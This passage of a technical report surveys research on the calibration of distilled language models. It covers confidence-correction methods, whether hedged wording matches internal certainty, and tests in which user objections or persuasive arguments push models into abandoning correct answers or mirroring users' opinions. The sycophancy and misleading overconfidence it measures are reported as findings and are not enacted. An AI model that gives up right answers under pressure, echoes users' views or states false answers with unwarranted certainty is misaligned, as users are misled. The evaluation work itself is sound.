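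The results from Zhang and colleagues don't establish the "scaling law of miscalibration" they also describe, in which more capable models remain overconfident. They asked 12 commercial and open-weight models the same chemistry questions. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 83.8% of the time and stated an average confidence of 83.8%, while GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Several others stated nearly 100% confidence throughout.

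That test includes one comparison between a distilled model and a larger one from the same series. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 57.6% of the questions correctly and stated 100% confidence on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 61.9% correctly and stated 98.4%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 points larger for Flash, mostly because Flash was less accurate. However, Pro may not have been Flash's teacher, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance because the test had only about 210 questions.

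#### From self-distillation to a frontier teacher

In all of the training experiments, each model learned from itself plus a hint rather than from a frontier model, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to a small model distilled from, say, Claude Opus 5.5.

The same problem probably affects distillation from a frontier teacher, because the teacher knows more than its student even without a hint, and that extra knowledge plays the same role. If the teacher is right to state 95% confidence on questions that the student answers correctly 40% of the time, a student that copies the number is overconfident by 55 points. Training only on the teacher's correct answers adds a selection effect like the one in the third proposition, because the training data then contains no confident answers that are wrong. Both claims are inferences from the theory, and testing them would require comparing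 a teacher, a student and a fine-tuning control on the same questions.

### Why distillation can also improve calibration

Earlier research on distillation mostly suggested the opposite. Brown and Russell cite a 2021 analysis by Zhou and colleagues, *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, as arguing that training on a teacher's probabilities prevents overconfidence and improves calibration.

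Ordinary fine-tuning on a single correct answer pushes the probability the student gives that answer towards 1, while logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probability, such as 0.70. If answers to questions of that kind are correct 70% of the time, the student is calibrated on them.

Theoretical work by Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) gives a reason this might matter most for small students. To reach a given loss, a network needs on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ neurons with soft labels (probabilities) and $1/\gamma^4$ with hard labels (single answers), where $\gamma$ measures how cleanly the categories separate. At $\gamma = 0.1$, that is 100 neurons compared with 10,000, ignoring constants. The result covers how well a small network can learn, but not how well it judges its answers.

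These findings are compatible with the Salesforce study because the two measured different kinds of confidence. The Salesforce study examined the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, with teacher and student seeing the same question. Zhang and colleagues measured the confidence score a model writes, after training in which the teacher saw more than the student. A student could match its teacher's probabilities closely and still write a confidence of "1.0" after every answer.

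Whether distillation appears to help or hurt calibration also depends on what the student is compared with. Suppose a calibrated teacher is right 88% of the time, and a student matches its average confidence of 88% but is right only 84% of the time. The student is overconfident by 4 points, while the teacher is not overconfident. If ordinary fine-tuning would have produced the same accuracy with 95% confidence, distillation has cut the gap from 11 points to 4. If the student's accuracy drops to 60% on unfamiliar work and its confidence stays at 88%, the gap is 28 points.

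So training a student to match its teacher's probabilities should improve the student's calibration when the teacher is well calibrated on the questions at hand, has no extra information, and isn't much more capable than the student. The benefit shrinks as the capability gap grows, and an overconfident teacher, or one given a hint, can make the student's calibration worse. Response distillation from one sampled answer per question provides less of this benefit.

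### Replacing the confidence target

The correction that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps the teacher's help with the answer but discards its confidence. For each question, the student makes several attempts and a checker marks them. The share it gets right is

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct attempt $a_k$ and 0 for a wrong one. The method then writes this share over the confidence in the student's answer, and over the confidence in the hint that the teacher sees. Training proceeds as before.

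For the question that the student gets right 4 times in 10, eight attempts will most likely produce three successes, which makes the target 0.375 instead of nearly 1. A single target is noisy, with a standard error of 0.17, but the errors tend to cancel over many questions. With one attempt, the target could only be 0 or 1. The researchers found that four or fewer attempts left the model overconfident, and they settled on eight.

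The correction adds almost no computation to SDPO, which already generates several attempts per question. With SDFT, it requires eight extra attempts per question during training. Neither version slows down the finished model.

The next table uses the same format as the last one, and a negative gap means underconfidence.

| Model and task | SDFT, corrected | SDPO, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.0 / 38.2 / −11.8 | 80.3 / 77.0 / −3.3 |
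| Qwen3-8B, tools | 70.6 / 69.9 / −0.7 | 70.9 / 65.2 / −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 44.8 / 52.9 / 8.1 | 64.0 / 86.7 / 22.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 72.1 / 89.1 / 17.0 | 67.6 / 78.6 / 11.0 |

The correction brought the gap closer to zero in all eight cases, with almost no loss of accuracy. Qwen3-8B's strict ranking on the tool task recovered from 0.085 to 0.555. In one example, both versions of a model mistakenly added inputs that weren't called for when asked to fetch a Bible verse. The stated confidence was 1.00 for the ordinary version and 0.10 for the corrected one.

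Reinforcement learning with a penalty for miscalibration did worse overall than the correction. One such method, RLCR, had almost the same calibration error as the correction with Qwen3-8B on science questions (0.143 against 0.141), but much lower accuracy (65.8% against 80.3%).

Qwen3-8B's gap on tools was only −0.7 points, but its calibration error was still 0.228, so overconfidence on some answers must have offset underconfidence on others.

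The correction can also make models underconfident. After corrected SDFT, Qwen3-8B stated 38.2% confidence on science questions and got 50.0% right. One possible cause is that the attempts during training used a temperature of 1.0 while the tests used 0.6, at which models usually make fewer random mistakes. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, stated about 30% confidence and was right about 58% of the time. It understated its accuracy by 28 points, although Zhang and colleagues present its low confidence as an accurate signal of its limits.

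The corrected confidence didn't transfer well to new tasks either. When Qwen3-8B was trained on science and tested on tool use, it stated 95.4% confidence with 64.7% accuracy, almost as overconfident as before any training. When it was trained on tool use and tested on science, its calibration error was 0.358, better than the 0.599 after ordinary SDFT, but it was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A team using this method should include every type of work the student will do in the training data.

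For tasks without an automatic checker, the researchers used agreement between the student's attempts and one answer from the teacher, which was given the hint. This substitute raised the calibration error only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on science and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tools. The method still depends on good hints.

### Taking the target from internal activations

Another way to set the confidence target is to read it from the model's activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) does this for factual questions, using a probe that predicts whether the model's own answer is right. Brown and Russell's probe instead predicted which option was right.

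The probe reads a reasoning model's activations at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question, replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, and discarded answers whose wording didn't fit the new number. They then fine-tuned the base version of the same model on the remaining answers. The fine-tuned model outputs its confidence as plain text, so users don't need the probe.

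Qwen3-14B was asked which British city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe scored the answer at 0.665, so the training text kept "York" and changed the confidence to 66 in both places. The method trains the model to state lower confidence in the wrong answer, but doesn't correct the answer.

The table compares confidence targets for Qwen3-14B. All training questions came from TriviaQA, and the "new sets" are three other collections of factual questions.

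| Confidence target | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new sets | AUROC, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The model's own stated number | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Success rate on the question | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe score averaged per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Fine-tuning without changing the numbers barely helped, so the improvement came from the new targets. Ministral-3-8B, the other model tested, showed a similar pattern.

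The success rate, the same kind of target that the Salesforce correction uses, did much worse here than the probe, even though it was the more accurate label. With ten samples, its typical error against a question's true success rate was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the probe.

To find out why, Xi and colleagues built two hybrid targets. One ranked the training examples by success rate but took its values from the probe's range. Its calibration error on the new sets was no better than with success rates alone (0.233). The other used the probe's ranking with the success rates' values, and calibration error fell to 0.145. Most of the benefit came from questions that the model almost never got right.

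Xi and colleagues' explanation is that the probe can only use information in the model's activations, so the student can learn to produce the same signal. Success rates also reflect differences between questions that don't show up in those activations, and the student can only memorize these one question at a time. As evidence, even on the training questions, students reproduced the probe's labels more closely than the success rates. Xi and colleagues say the experiment is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

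The evidence doesn't yet show that success rates are a poor target in general. Zhang and colleagues recalculate them as the student improves and train on the student's own text, while Xi and colleagues fix their labels in advance. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same model and questions.

The probe method has a serious weakness because a model's internal state when it firmly holds a false belief looks much like its state when it knows the answer. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, the probe's average score was still 0.67 when the model chose the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options. The student's confidence also stayed high.

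The probe's confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated on other types of task. When applied to mathematics, the probe trained on TriviaQA still ranked answers well (an AUROC of 0.864) but had a calibration error of 0.398. The model got 73% of the probe's training questions right, compared with 94% of the mathematics problems.

This is also self-distillation, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. A team can use it on a student it has already distilled from a stronger teacher if it has the student's weights and some questions with known answers.

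### Skipping examples where the teacher is unsure

The methods so far change the confidence target. Another September 2026 method instead controls when the student learns from its teacher. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) tested it with teachers larger than their students, though mostly on older models such as GPT-2, OPT and Gemma 2.

The method estimates each model's uncertainty by running it several times with some of its internal connections randomly switched off. The more the predictions change between runs, the higher the uncertainty. When uncertainty is unusually high for the teacher but not for the student, training skips the update. Otherwise, the loss varies by token. Where the teacher's uncertainty is no higher than the student's, the student learns to cover all of the teacher's likely tokens, as in logit distillation. Elsewhere, the loss takes the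 on-policy form, which favors a few likely tokens.

The students scored somewhat higher as a result. A 1.3-billion-parameter coding model solved 62.4% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test, compared with 60.3% for the best alternative. A small mathematics model solved 73.9% of the problems in GSM8K, compared with 72.2%.

The new method did not improve the students' calibration. On next-token predictions by small GPT-2 students, its default version had a calibration error of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for plain logit distillation. All the students had similar accuracy, between 43% and 47%, but their average confidence was 79% after the new method and 67% after logit distillation. Sengupta and colleagues accept that their method isn't the best calibrated, but argue that the test is unfair because it counts only one next word as correct when several might be reasonable.

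That objection explains why all the errors are high, but it explains less of the difference between methods. The softest version of the new method had an average confidence of 68%, almost the same as logit distillation's, but its calibration error was still 0.28. The comparison also supports the older case for matching probabilities, because the loss that makes a student cover all of its teacher's alternatives produced the least overconfident student. The comparison didn't include a student trained without a teacher, so it can't show an improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

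The skipping rule also risks leaving mistakes uncorrected, because a student can be sure of a wrong answer. Sengupta and colleagues checked whether the teacher's answers were less factual in the cases the rule skipped. The answers scored 25.2 out of 100 in those cases and 28.6 elsewhere, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The repeated runs added 42% to training time for general instructions and about 170% for code, so the method best suits a team that wants better answers from a very small student and plans to calibrate its confidence separately.

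## Checking whether the wording matches the model's certainty

Most users never see a confidence score, so they judge how sure a model is from phrases such as "probably", "I think" or "the answer is". In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the statements that an AI had got wrong. People accepted 59% of these statements without the hedges and 34% with them, while their acceptance of the correct statements, which were never hedged, hardly changed.

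*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. This matters for the many distilled models that are reasoning models, because they explain their answers at great length.

A model's wording needs its own test, because good confidence scores don't guarantee appropriate wording. For example, a probe might assign an answer a 40% chance of being right while the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with no hedge.

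### The faithfulness score

Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds, which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) defines as the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed comparing decisiveness with the model's internal confidence, meaning how strongly the model favours the claim regardless of how it phrases it. A model that is equally likely to give two contradictory answers should hedge whichever one it gives.

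For one step $s$ of a model's written reasoning, with decisiveness $D$ and internal confidence $C$, the faithfulness score is

$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

Suppose a model's internal confidence that Sydney is the capital is 0.70. If it writes "The capital is probably Sydney", the decisiveness is about 0.69 and the score is 0.99. If it writes "The capital is Sydney", the decisiveness is 1 and the score is 0.70.

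Both sentences are false, but that doesn't affect the score. If the model's internal confidence in Sydney were 1, the flat sentence would get a perfect score. Faithfulness measures whether the wording matches the model's certainty, so a tester has to measure accuracy separately.

Taking a plain average of the scores across a dataset rewards a model that is nearly always confident and always sounds sure. Yona and colleagues therefore divided the confidence scale into equal bins and gave each bin the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that this method is flawed because it gives empty bins a score of 0.5. With ten bins, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1 would score only 0.70.

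A newer version covers only the range of confidence that the model uses. This removes the penalty but makes high scores easier to get. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, and every sentence it writes has a decisiveness of 0.75, it scores 0.925 even though its wording doesn't vary with its confidence.

### How the Yale study measured it

In June 2026, Gani, Meskin and colleagues at Yale applied the newer score to seven reasoning models in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested the models on 756 to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, which cover competition mathematics (AIME), law (LegalBench), short mystery-like stories (MuSR), graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA) and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE).

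There is no agreed way to measure internal confidence, so the researchers used three estimates:

- The token estimate, called DeepConf, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on one candidate.
- The hidden-state estimate combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations and carries over some of the confidence from earlier steps.
- The resampling estimate restarts the model ten times from the same point and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

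Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive the wording was. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.88 on short answers containing hedges, but at only 0.63 on longer texts. Reasoning steps are often a paragraph long, so the lower figure may be the better estimate for them.

The judge's instructions also affect what counts as decisive. Under them, "not enough information" gets the maximum rating because the wording is firm, even though the model has declined to answer. A bare question gets a rating near zero, so reasoning full of questions such as "Is that right?" is rated very uncertain.

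### A student compared with its teacher

The main student in Gani and colleagues' study is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the distilled model whose stated confidence Del and colleagues tested. On both HLE and SuperGPQA, the student was more decisive than the full DeepSeek-R1 and had higher internal confidence by the token estimate, although it got fewer answers right.

Their faithfulness scores hardly reflect this. The student scored 0.785 on HLE, compared with 0.736 for R1, and 0.766 on SuperGPQA, compared with 0.769.

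The scores can be similar because the formula uses only the difference between decisiveness and confidence. Suppose a teacher has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.7, while its student has 0.7 and 0.9. Both score 0.8, but the student sounds much surer. If the student is also wrong more often, its wording is more misleading than the teacher's, but the faithfulness score does not reflect this.

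The student's results with the ordinary prompt show how weak the link between its wording and its accuracy was.

| Test | Right answers | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 76.2% | 0.67 |
| MuSR | 63.9% | 0.67 |
| AIME | 62.8% | 0.83 |
| SuperGPQA | 40.4% | 0.74 |
| HLE | 6.3% | 0.68 |

The student's wording was about as certain on HLE as on LegalBench, where the student was right twelve times as often. Its reasoning would have given readers little warning that almost all of its HLE answers were wrong.

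The HLE figures don't show an overconfidence gap of 62 points, though, because decisiveness here is an average over the reasoning steps, and a step can deserve firm wording even if the final answer is wrong. Much of the student's reasoning on HLE also ran close to the length limit, so the student may have failed some questions because it never finished its answer.

Mismatches within the reasoning also cancel out in the averages. On HLE, the student's average decisiveness was only 0.05 below its average token confidence, but the typical mismatch on a single step was 0.21, so its wording must have been too strong at some steps and too weak at others.

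### Why distillation can push the wording either way

Gani and colleagues also compared the student with Qwen3-8B, which has the same base model. Qwen3-8B had very high token confidence but hesitant wording, and scored 0.546 on HLE and 0.586 on LegalBench. The student had lower token confidence and more decisive wording, so its wording matched its confidence more closely and it scored higher, with 0.785 on HLE and 0.793 on LegalBench.

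The apparent gain in faithful wording can't show how distillation affects a model that has had none, because the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Qwen3-8B among the family's distilled models. The comparison is therefore between two teachers and two training recipes.

Another comparison in the study gave the opposite result. It used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers present this as a test of reasoning training, but it also tests response distillation, because R1 wrote the training text. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, with the faithfulness score calculated from the token estimate.

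| Model | Decisiveness | Token estimate | Hidden-state estimate | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on R1's text | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on R1's text | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Both models used far more hesitant wording after training on R1's text. Both estimates of Llama's internal confidence rose slightly. Qwen's token confidence fell, but the decisiveness of its wording fell about four times as much. Both models had picked up R1's expressions of doubt and self-correction without a matching drop in internal confidence. The study has no version trained on long reasoning from another source, so the cause could be long reasoning in general rather than R1's.

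The models' starting points may explain why the two comparisons disagree. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" in models' reasoning. Qwen3-8B used the most in its reasoning mode, an older 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 used fewer, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off used far fewer. If training on R1's text moves a model towards a moderate level of hesitation, it would make an ordinary chat model sound less certain and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode sound more certain.

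That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. It also can't be complete, because the 8B student ended up more decisive than R1 instead of matching it.

The information given to the teacher during training also affects how often the student uses hesitation words. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, the older distilled model used an average of 182.5 hesitation words per maths problem when it worked unaided, but only 8.8 when it was given the full solution. Self-distillation from a teacher that had the solution then made the students use fewer of these words. But *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that hesitation words became more common during training with a different self-distillation method. Knowing that a model is distilled therefore isn't enough to predict whether its wording will be too confident or too cautious.

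Training a student model not to express doubt in its reasoning can make it much less accurate. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. Accuracy on AIME'24 fell from 50% to 30% for the 7-billion-parameter R1 student and from 80% to 43% for the 32-billion-parameter student. The test is small, but accuracy fell in all five models tested. If a student sounds too hesitant, changing only the wording of its final answer is safer.

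### When the estimates disagree

The conclusions also depend on how the researchers estimate internal confidence. Across whole pieces of reasoning, the rank correlation with decisiveness was 0.63 for the token estimate but 0.10 for the resampling estimate. The 8B student averaged a higher faithfulness score than the larger reasoning model QwQ-32B on two of the three estimates, and a lower score on the resampling estimate.

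In one LegalBench example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence overruled an earlier court decision. Its reasoning had a decisiveness of 0.57. The three estimates of its internal confidence were 0.68, 0.73 and 0.88, so the faithfulness score for the same text ranged from 0.87 to 0.62.

The resampling estimate can be higher for a simple mistake than for a correct answer. On a MuSR question about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B gave a short wrong answer with a resampling confidence of 1. The 8B student reached the right answer after 147 steps of reasoning, but its confidence was 0.54, probably because a new attempt has more chances to diverge when the reasoning is long.

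The token estimate has a different problem, which is that its scale isn't a probability. It averages the negative logarithms of the five highest next-token probabilities, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. If the leading token has a probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each, the estimate is

$$\frac{-(\ln 0.96 + 4\ln 0.01)}{5 \times 8} = 0.46$$

The model is almost certain of its next word, but the formula counts wording with a decisiveness of 0.46 as a perfect match. The researchers chose a divisor of 8 to suit the range they observed, and a different divisor would change every faithfulness score based on this estimate. Like any score based on token probabilities, the estimate may also partly reflect the wording instead of the model's confidence in its claims.

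The direct comparison between student and teacher uses only this estimate and two datasets. The full R1 also ran in a compressed form, and the study doesn't specify whether it was R1-0528, the release used to train the student. The small differences in faithfulness could easily change with another way of estimating confidence. The difference in decisiveness is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on that estimate.

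### What to check in a distilled model

A user of a distilled model mainly needs to know whether its wording helps readers separate right answers from wrong ones. Testing this doesn't require access to the model's internal values. The student and teacher answer the same questions from the intended job, and a judge model rates how decisive each final answer is. People who will use the system should also rate a sample, because the judge may interpret hedges differently than they do. Answers that decline the question should be counted separately.

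The tester can then treat decisiveness as a confidence score and calculate its AUROC and its averages for right and wrong answers. Suppose both models average 0.90 on right answers, but on wrong ones the teacher averages 0.60 and the student 0.88. Readers could often spot the teacher's doubtful answers from the wording, but almost never the student's.

Final answers need this check even if the reasoning has passed it. In the LegalBench example, QwQ-32B expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but stated its conclusion much more confidently. Asking some questions several times also helps, because a model that gives different answers in the same firm tone is not expressing its uncertainty.

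Results from checking one kind of task may not apply to another. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured the average internal confidence behind each hedge in 13 models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a distilled model, these averages differed from the confidence behind individual sentences by 0.11 on the same kind of task and by 0.22 on a different kind. The same model's "probably" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence in a contract summary than in a medical answer.

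In the Yale study, two prompts asking the 8B student to hedge more honestly barely changed its faithfulness score and left its decisiveness at about 0.67. Its accuracy on HLE rose from 6.3% to 8.0% with one prompt and 10.6% with the other.

A team with the model's weights can instead fine-tune the model on answers hedged to match how much its own answers vary, as Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. If the team doesn't have the weights, it can use a separate program to reword each answer to fit a confidence score, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does.

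Either remedy depends on how well the confidence signal behind it separates right answers from wrong ones. The experiment on human readers also tested hedges that the AI placed using its own uncertainty, and 69% of the statements it hedged were wrong. Readers' acceptance of those wrong statements fell from 57% to 41%, a change that wasn't statistically significant. Their acceptance of the correct statements it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. A test of any new wording should count how many right answers people stop believing, as well as how many wrong ones.

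## Testing how distilled models argue and respond to objections

A model can fail in three ways when a user objects to its answer. It can give up a right answer, refuse to correct a wrong one, or overrate its own side of the argument. Each failure needs its own test, because a model that never gives up a right answer may never change any answer, even a wrong one.

### Counting good and bad changes separately

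The flip rate is the share of initially right answers that a model abandons after an objection. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after a sound objection. Suppose three models each get 420 of 500 questions right. A user then objects to every answer, arguing for a wrong option if the model was right and for the right option if it was wrong.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers put right | All changes | Final score |
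|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60 of 420 | 20 of 80 | 80 | 76% |
| E | 20 of 420 | 60 of 80 | 80 | 92% |
| F | 0 of 420 | 0 of 80 | 0 | 84% |

Models D and E both changed their answers to 16% of the questions after objections, but D's accuracy fell by 8 points and E's rose by 8. Model F never changed an answer, so its flip rate was zero and it would get a perfect score on any test that challenged only right answers. E would still be the better choice for a user who sometimes knows more than the model.

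Subtracting the flip rate from the correction rate gives a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes sound objections from unsound ones. The result is 11 points for D, 70 for E and zero for F. A model that accepted every objection would also score zero.

Some flips are reasonable, because a model should give up an answer more easily when it was unsure to begin with. Bayes' rule shows how much more easily:

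$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in an answer, the odds that the answer is right are 9 to 1. An objection should convince the model that its answer is probably wrong only if the objection is more than nine times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. At 60% confidence, the objection only has to be more than 1.5 times as likely. A distilled model that judges its own answers badly therefore has a poor basis for deciding which objections to accept.

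Models also change their answers without any objection, as when a student rechecks a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. A tester should therefore ask some questions a second time with no objection, and subtract the rate at which those answers change from the rate measured with objections.

### How often a counter-argument changes a right answer

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured flip rates for seven models on 2,052 questions from MMLU. They wanted to test the effect of an argument without social pressure such as "I think you're wrong", so they used this procedure:

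1. In a separate session, they instruct a model to write an argument for one of the wrong options, in 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences. If the model refuses, they drop that item.
2. In a fresh session, they ask the question normally and keep it only if the model answers correctly.
3. They show the model the argument, with a short introduction stating that this reasoning supports another choice as correct.
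4. They ask the question again and count any answer except the right one as a flip.

In the main test, the researchers showed each model arguments it had written itself, without telling it so. In a second version, they added a note telling the model that it had produced the reasoning in an earlier session when asked the same question. They didn't mention that they had instructed it to defend a wrong option.

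| Model | Flip rate, anonymous argument | Flip rate, "your own" argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |

The larger model in each family was more stable, but size predicted stability poorly across families. Llama-3.3-70B flipped almost twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B, which is about an eighth of its size, and GPT-5.1 flipped more often than Qwen3.5-35B. Within the Qwen family, "larger" refers to total parameters. The 35B model uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it needs roughly as much computation per token as the 4B model, though much more memory.

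The study shows that a buyer can't infer a cheap model's stability from its accuracy, or from the stability of a similarly sized model by another developer. It doesn't test the effect of distillation, because it doesn't compare a teacher with its own student and has no fine-tuning control.

#### Arguments that seem to be the model's own

Telling a model that the argument was its own raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. The rate rose most for the two smallest Qwen models, by 18.7 and 15.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B was already flipping on nearly everything. A small model running as an agent that rereads its saved notes may therefore be less likely to reject a bad argument labeled "your earlier reasoning" than the same argument from someone else.

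#### The opponent and the subject

Models also challenged each other with the ten-sentence arguments. Differences between the challenged models explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, and differences between the models that wrote the arguments explained 12%. The most stable models wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments, so a strong teacher that is wrong could persuade its student to abandon a right answer.

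Choosing the most effective argument for each question raised Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate from 45.8% to 69.4%. GPT-5.1's rate rose only from 21.3% to 23.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. These increases are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each argument for how many of these same models it had flipped. Still, a small model may look more stable when tested only against its own arguments than it would against a better debater.

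Flip rates also depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over all the models and both versions of the test, they ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, and the rate in professional law was 74.7%. A company would therefore learn little about how a student handles objections in contract work by testing it on arithmetic.

#### What the flip rates leave out

Some flips probably reflect reasonable doubt, since the initial answers that models later changed contained more hedges than the ones they kept. But doubt can hardly explain a flip rate of 97%, which means a model adopts almost any option that someone argues for.

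Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't test whether the models would correct wrong answers, so a model like F would have ranked first. They also didn't include a condition that simply repeated the question, so the flip rates include any changes that would have happened without an objection. Finally, they switched off the models' reasoning modes, and a distilled reasoning model might respond differently if it could work through the objection first.

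### Models that hold firm

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) counted good and bad changes to answers separately. The researchers tested ten commercially hosted models on computer-generated images of shapes, gears, stacked blocks and similar scenes. A program computes each correct answer from the data used to draw the image, so the researchers know whether a change is an improvement.

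After each model's first answer, a simulated user made an assertion without giving reasons. The researchers calculated the adjusted figures by subtracting the rate at which models changed their answers in a control condition with no assertion. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate, adjusted | Wrong answers put right, adjusted | Wrong answers put right, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
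| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.9% | 6.2 | 15.4 | 37.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 57.1% | 10.8 | 28.0 | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.0% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.4% | 37.9 | 58.4 | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.0% | 64.6 | 58.3 | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.2% | 66.4 | 53.3 | 59.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small model by this report's definition, abandoned the fewest correct answers of the ten models. It also had the lowest adjusted rate of corrections, so Jawaid and colleagues describe holding firm and accepting correction as separate abilities.

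Gemini looks less stubborn in the unadjusted figures, which don't subtract the rate at which a model fixed its own mistakes in the control condition. That rate was 22% for Gemini and only about 3% for Grok 4.6, xAI's model. Without the adjustment, Gemini fixed a larger share of its mistakes than Grok did. Gemini was also the most accurate model in the test, so its remaining mistakes may have been harder.

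Gemini also changed its answers readily in a separate experiment with open-ended questions, where the researchers showed each model answers from three invented peers who all agreed. Its adjusted correction rate rose to 77 points, while its adjusted flip rate was still only 10. A single assertion from a user is therefore too narrow a test of whether a model will accept correction.

The adjusted correction rate minus the adjusted flip rate is about 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17 for Grok and 9 for Gemini. It is negative for Luna (−6) and Sonnet 5 (−13), which gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. "Correction" has a slightly different meaning here than elsewhere in this report, because the user offered no argument and a model could tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one only by looking at the image again.

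The cheaper model gave way more often in both family comparisons in the table. Luna and Sol corrected about the same share of their mistakes, but Luna's flip rate was 27 points higher. Sonnet 5's flip rate was 30 points higher than Opus 5's. The test included no larger Gemini model, so it can't show whether Flash gives way less often than larger models in its family. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because Gemini, Grok and the Claude models ran with a little reasoning and the two GPT models ran with none.

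### Arguments about opinions

Small models can also resist pressure on questions without an agreed answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, free will, vaccine safety and pension reform. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in five-turn conversations. On each topic, it argued for a claim in one conversation, argued against it in another, and played an undecided user in a third.

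The researchers count a model as mirroring the user on a topic if it ends up agreeing with a position when the user supports it and disagreeing with the same position when the user opposes it. They measured this in conversations where the user keeps asking for the model's opinion and in conversations where the user argues without ever asking for it. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged the final replies.

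The table pairs large and small models from the same developers and gives the share of topics on which each mirrored the user.

| Large model / small model | User asks for an opinion | User argues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 23.7% / 5.3% | 36.8% / 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 55.3% / 52.6% | 76.3% / 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash | 21.1% / 60.5% | 86.8% / 86.8% |
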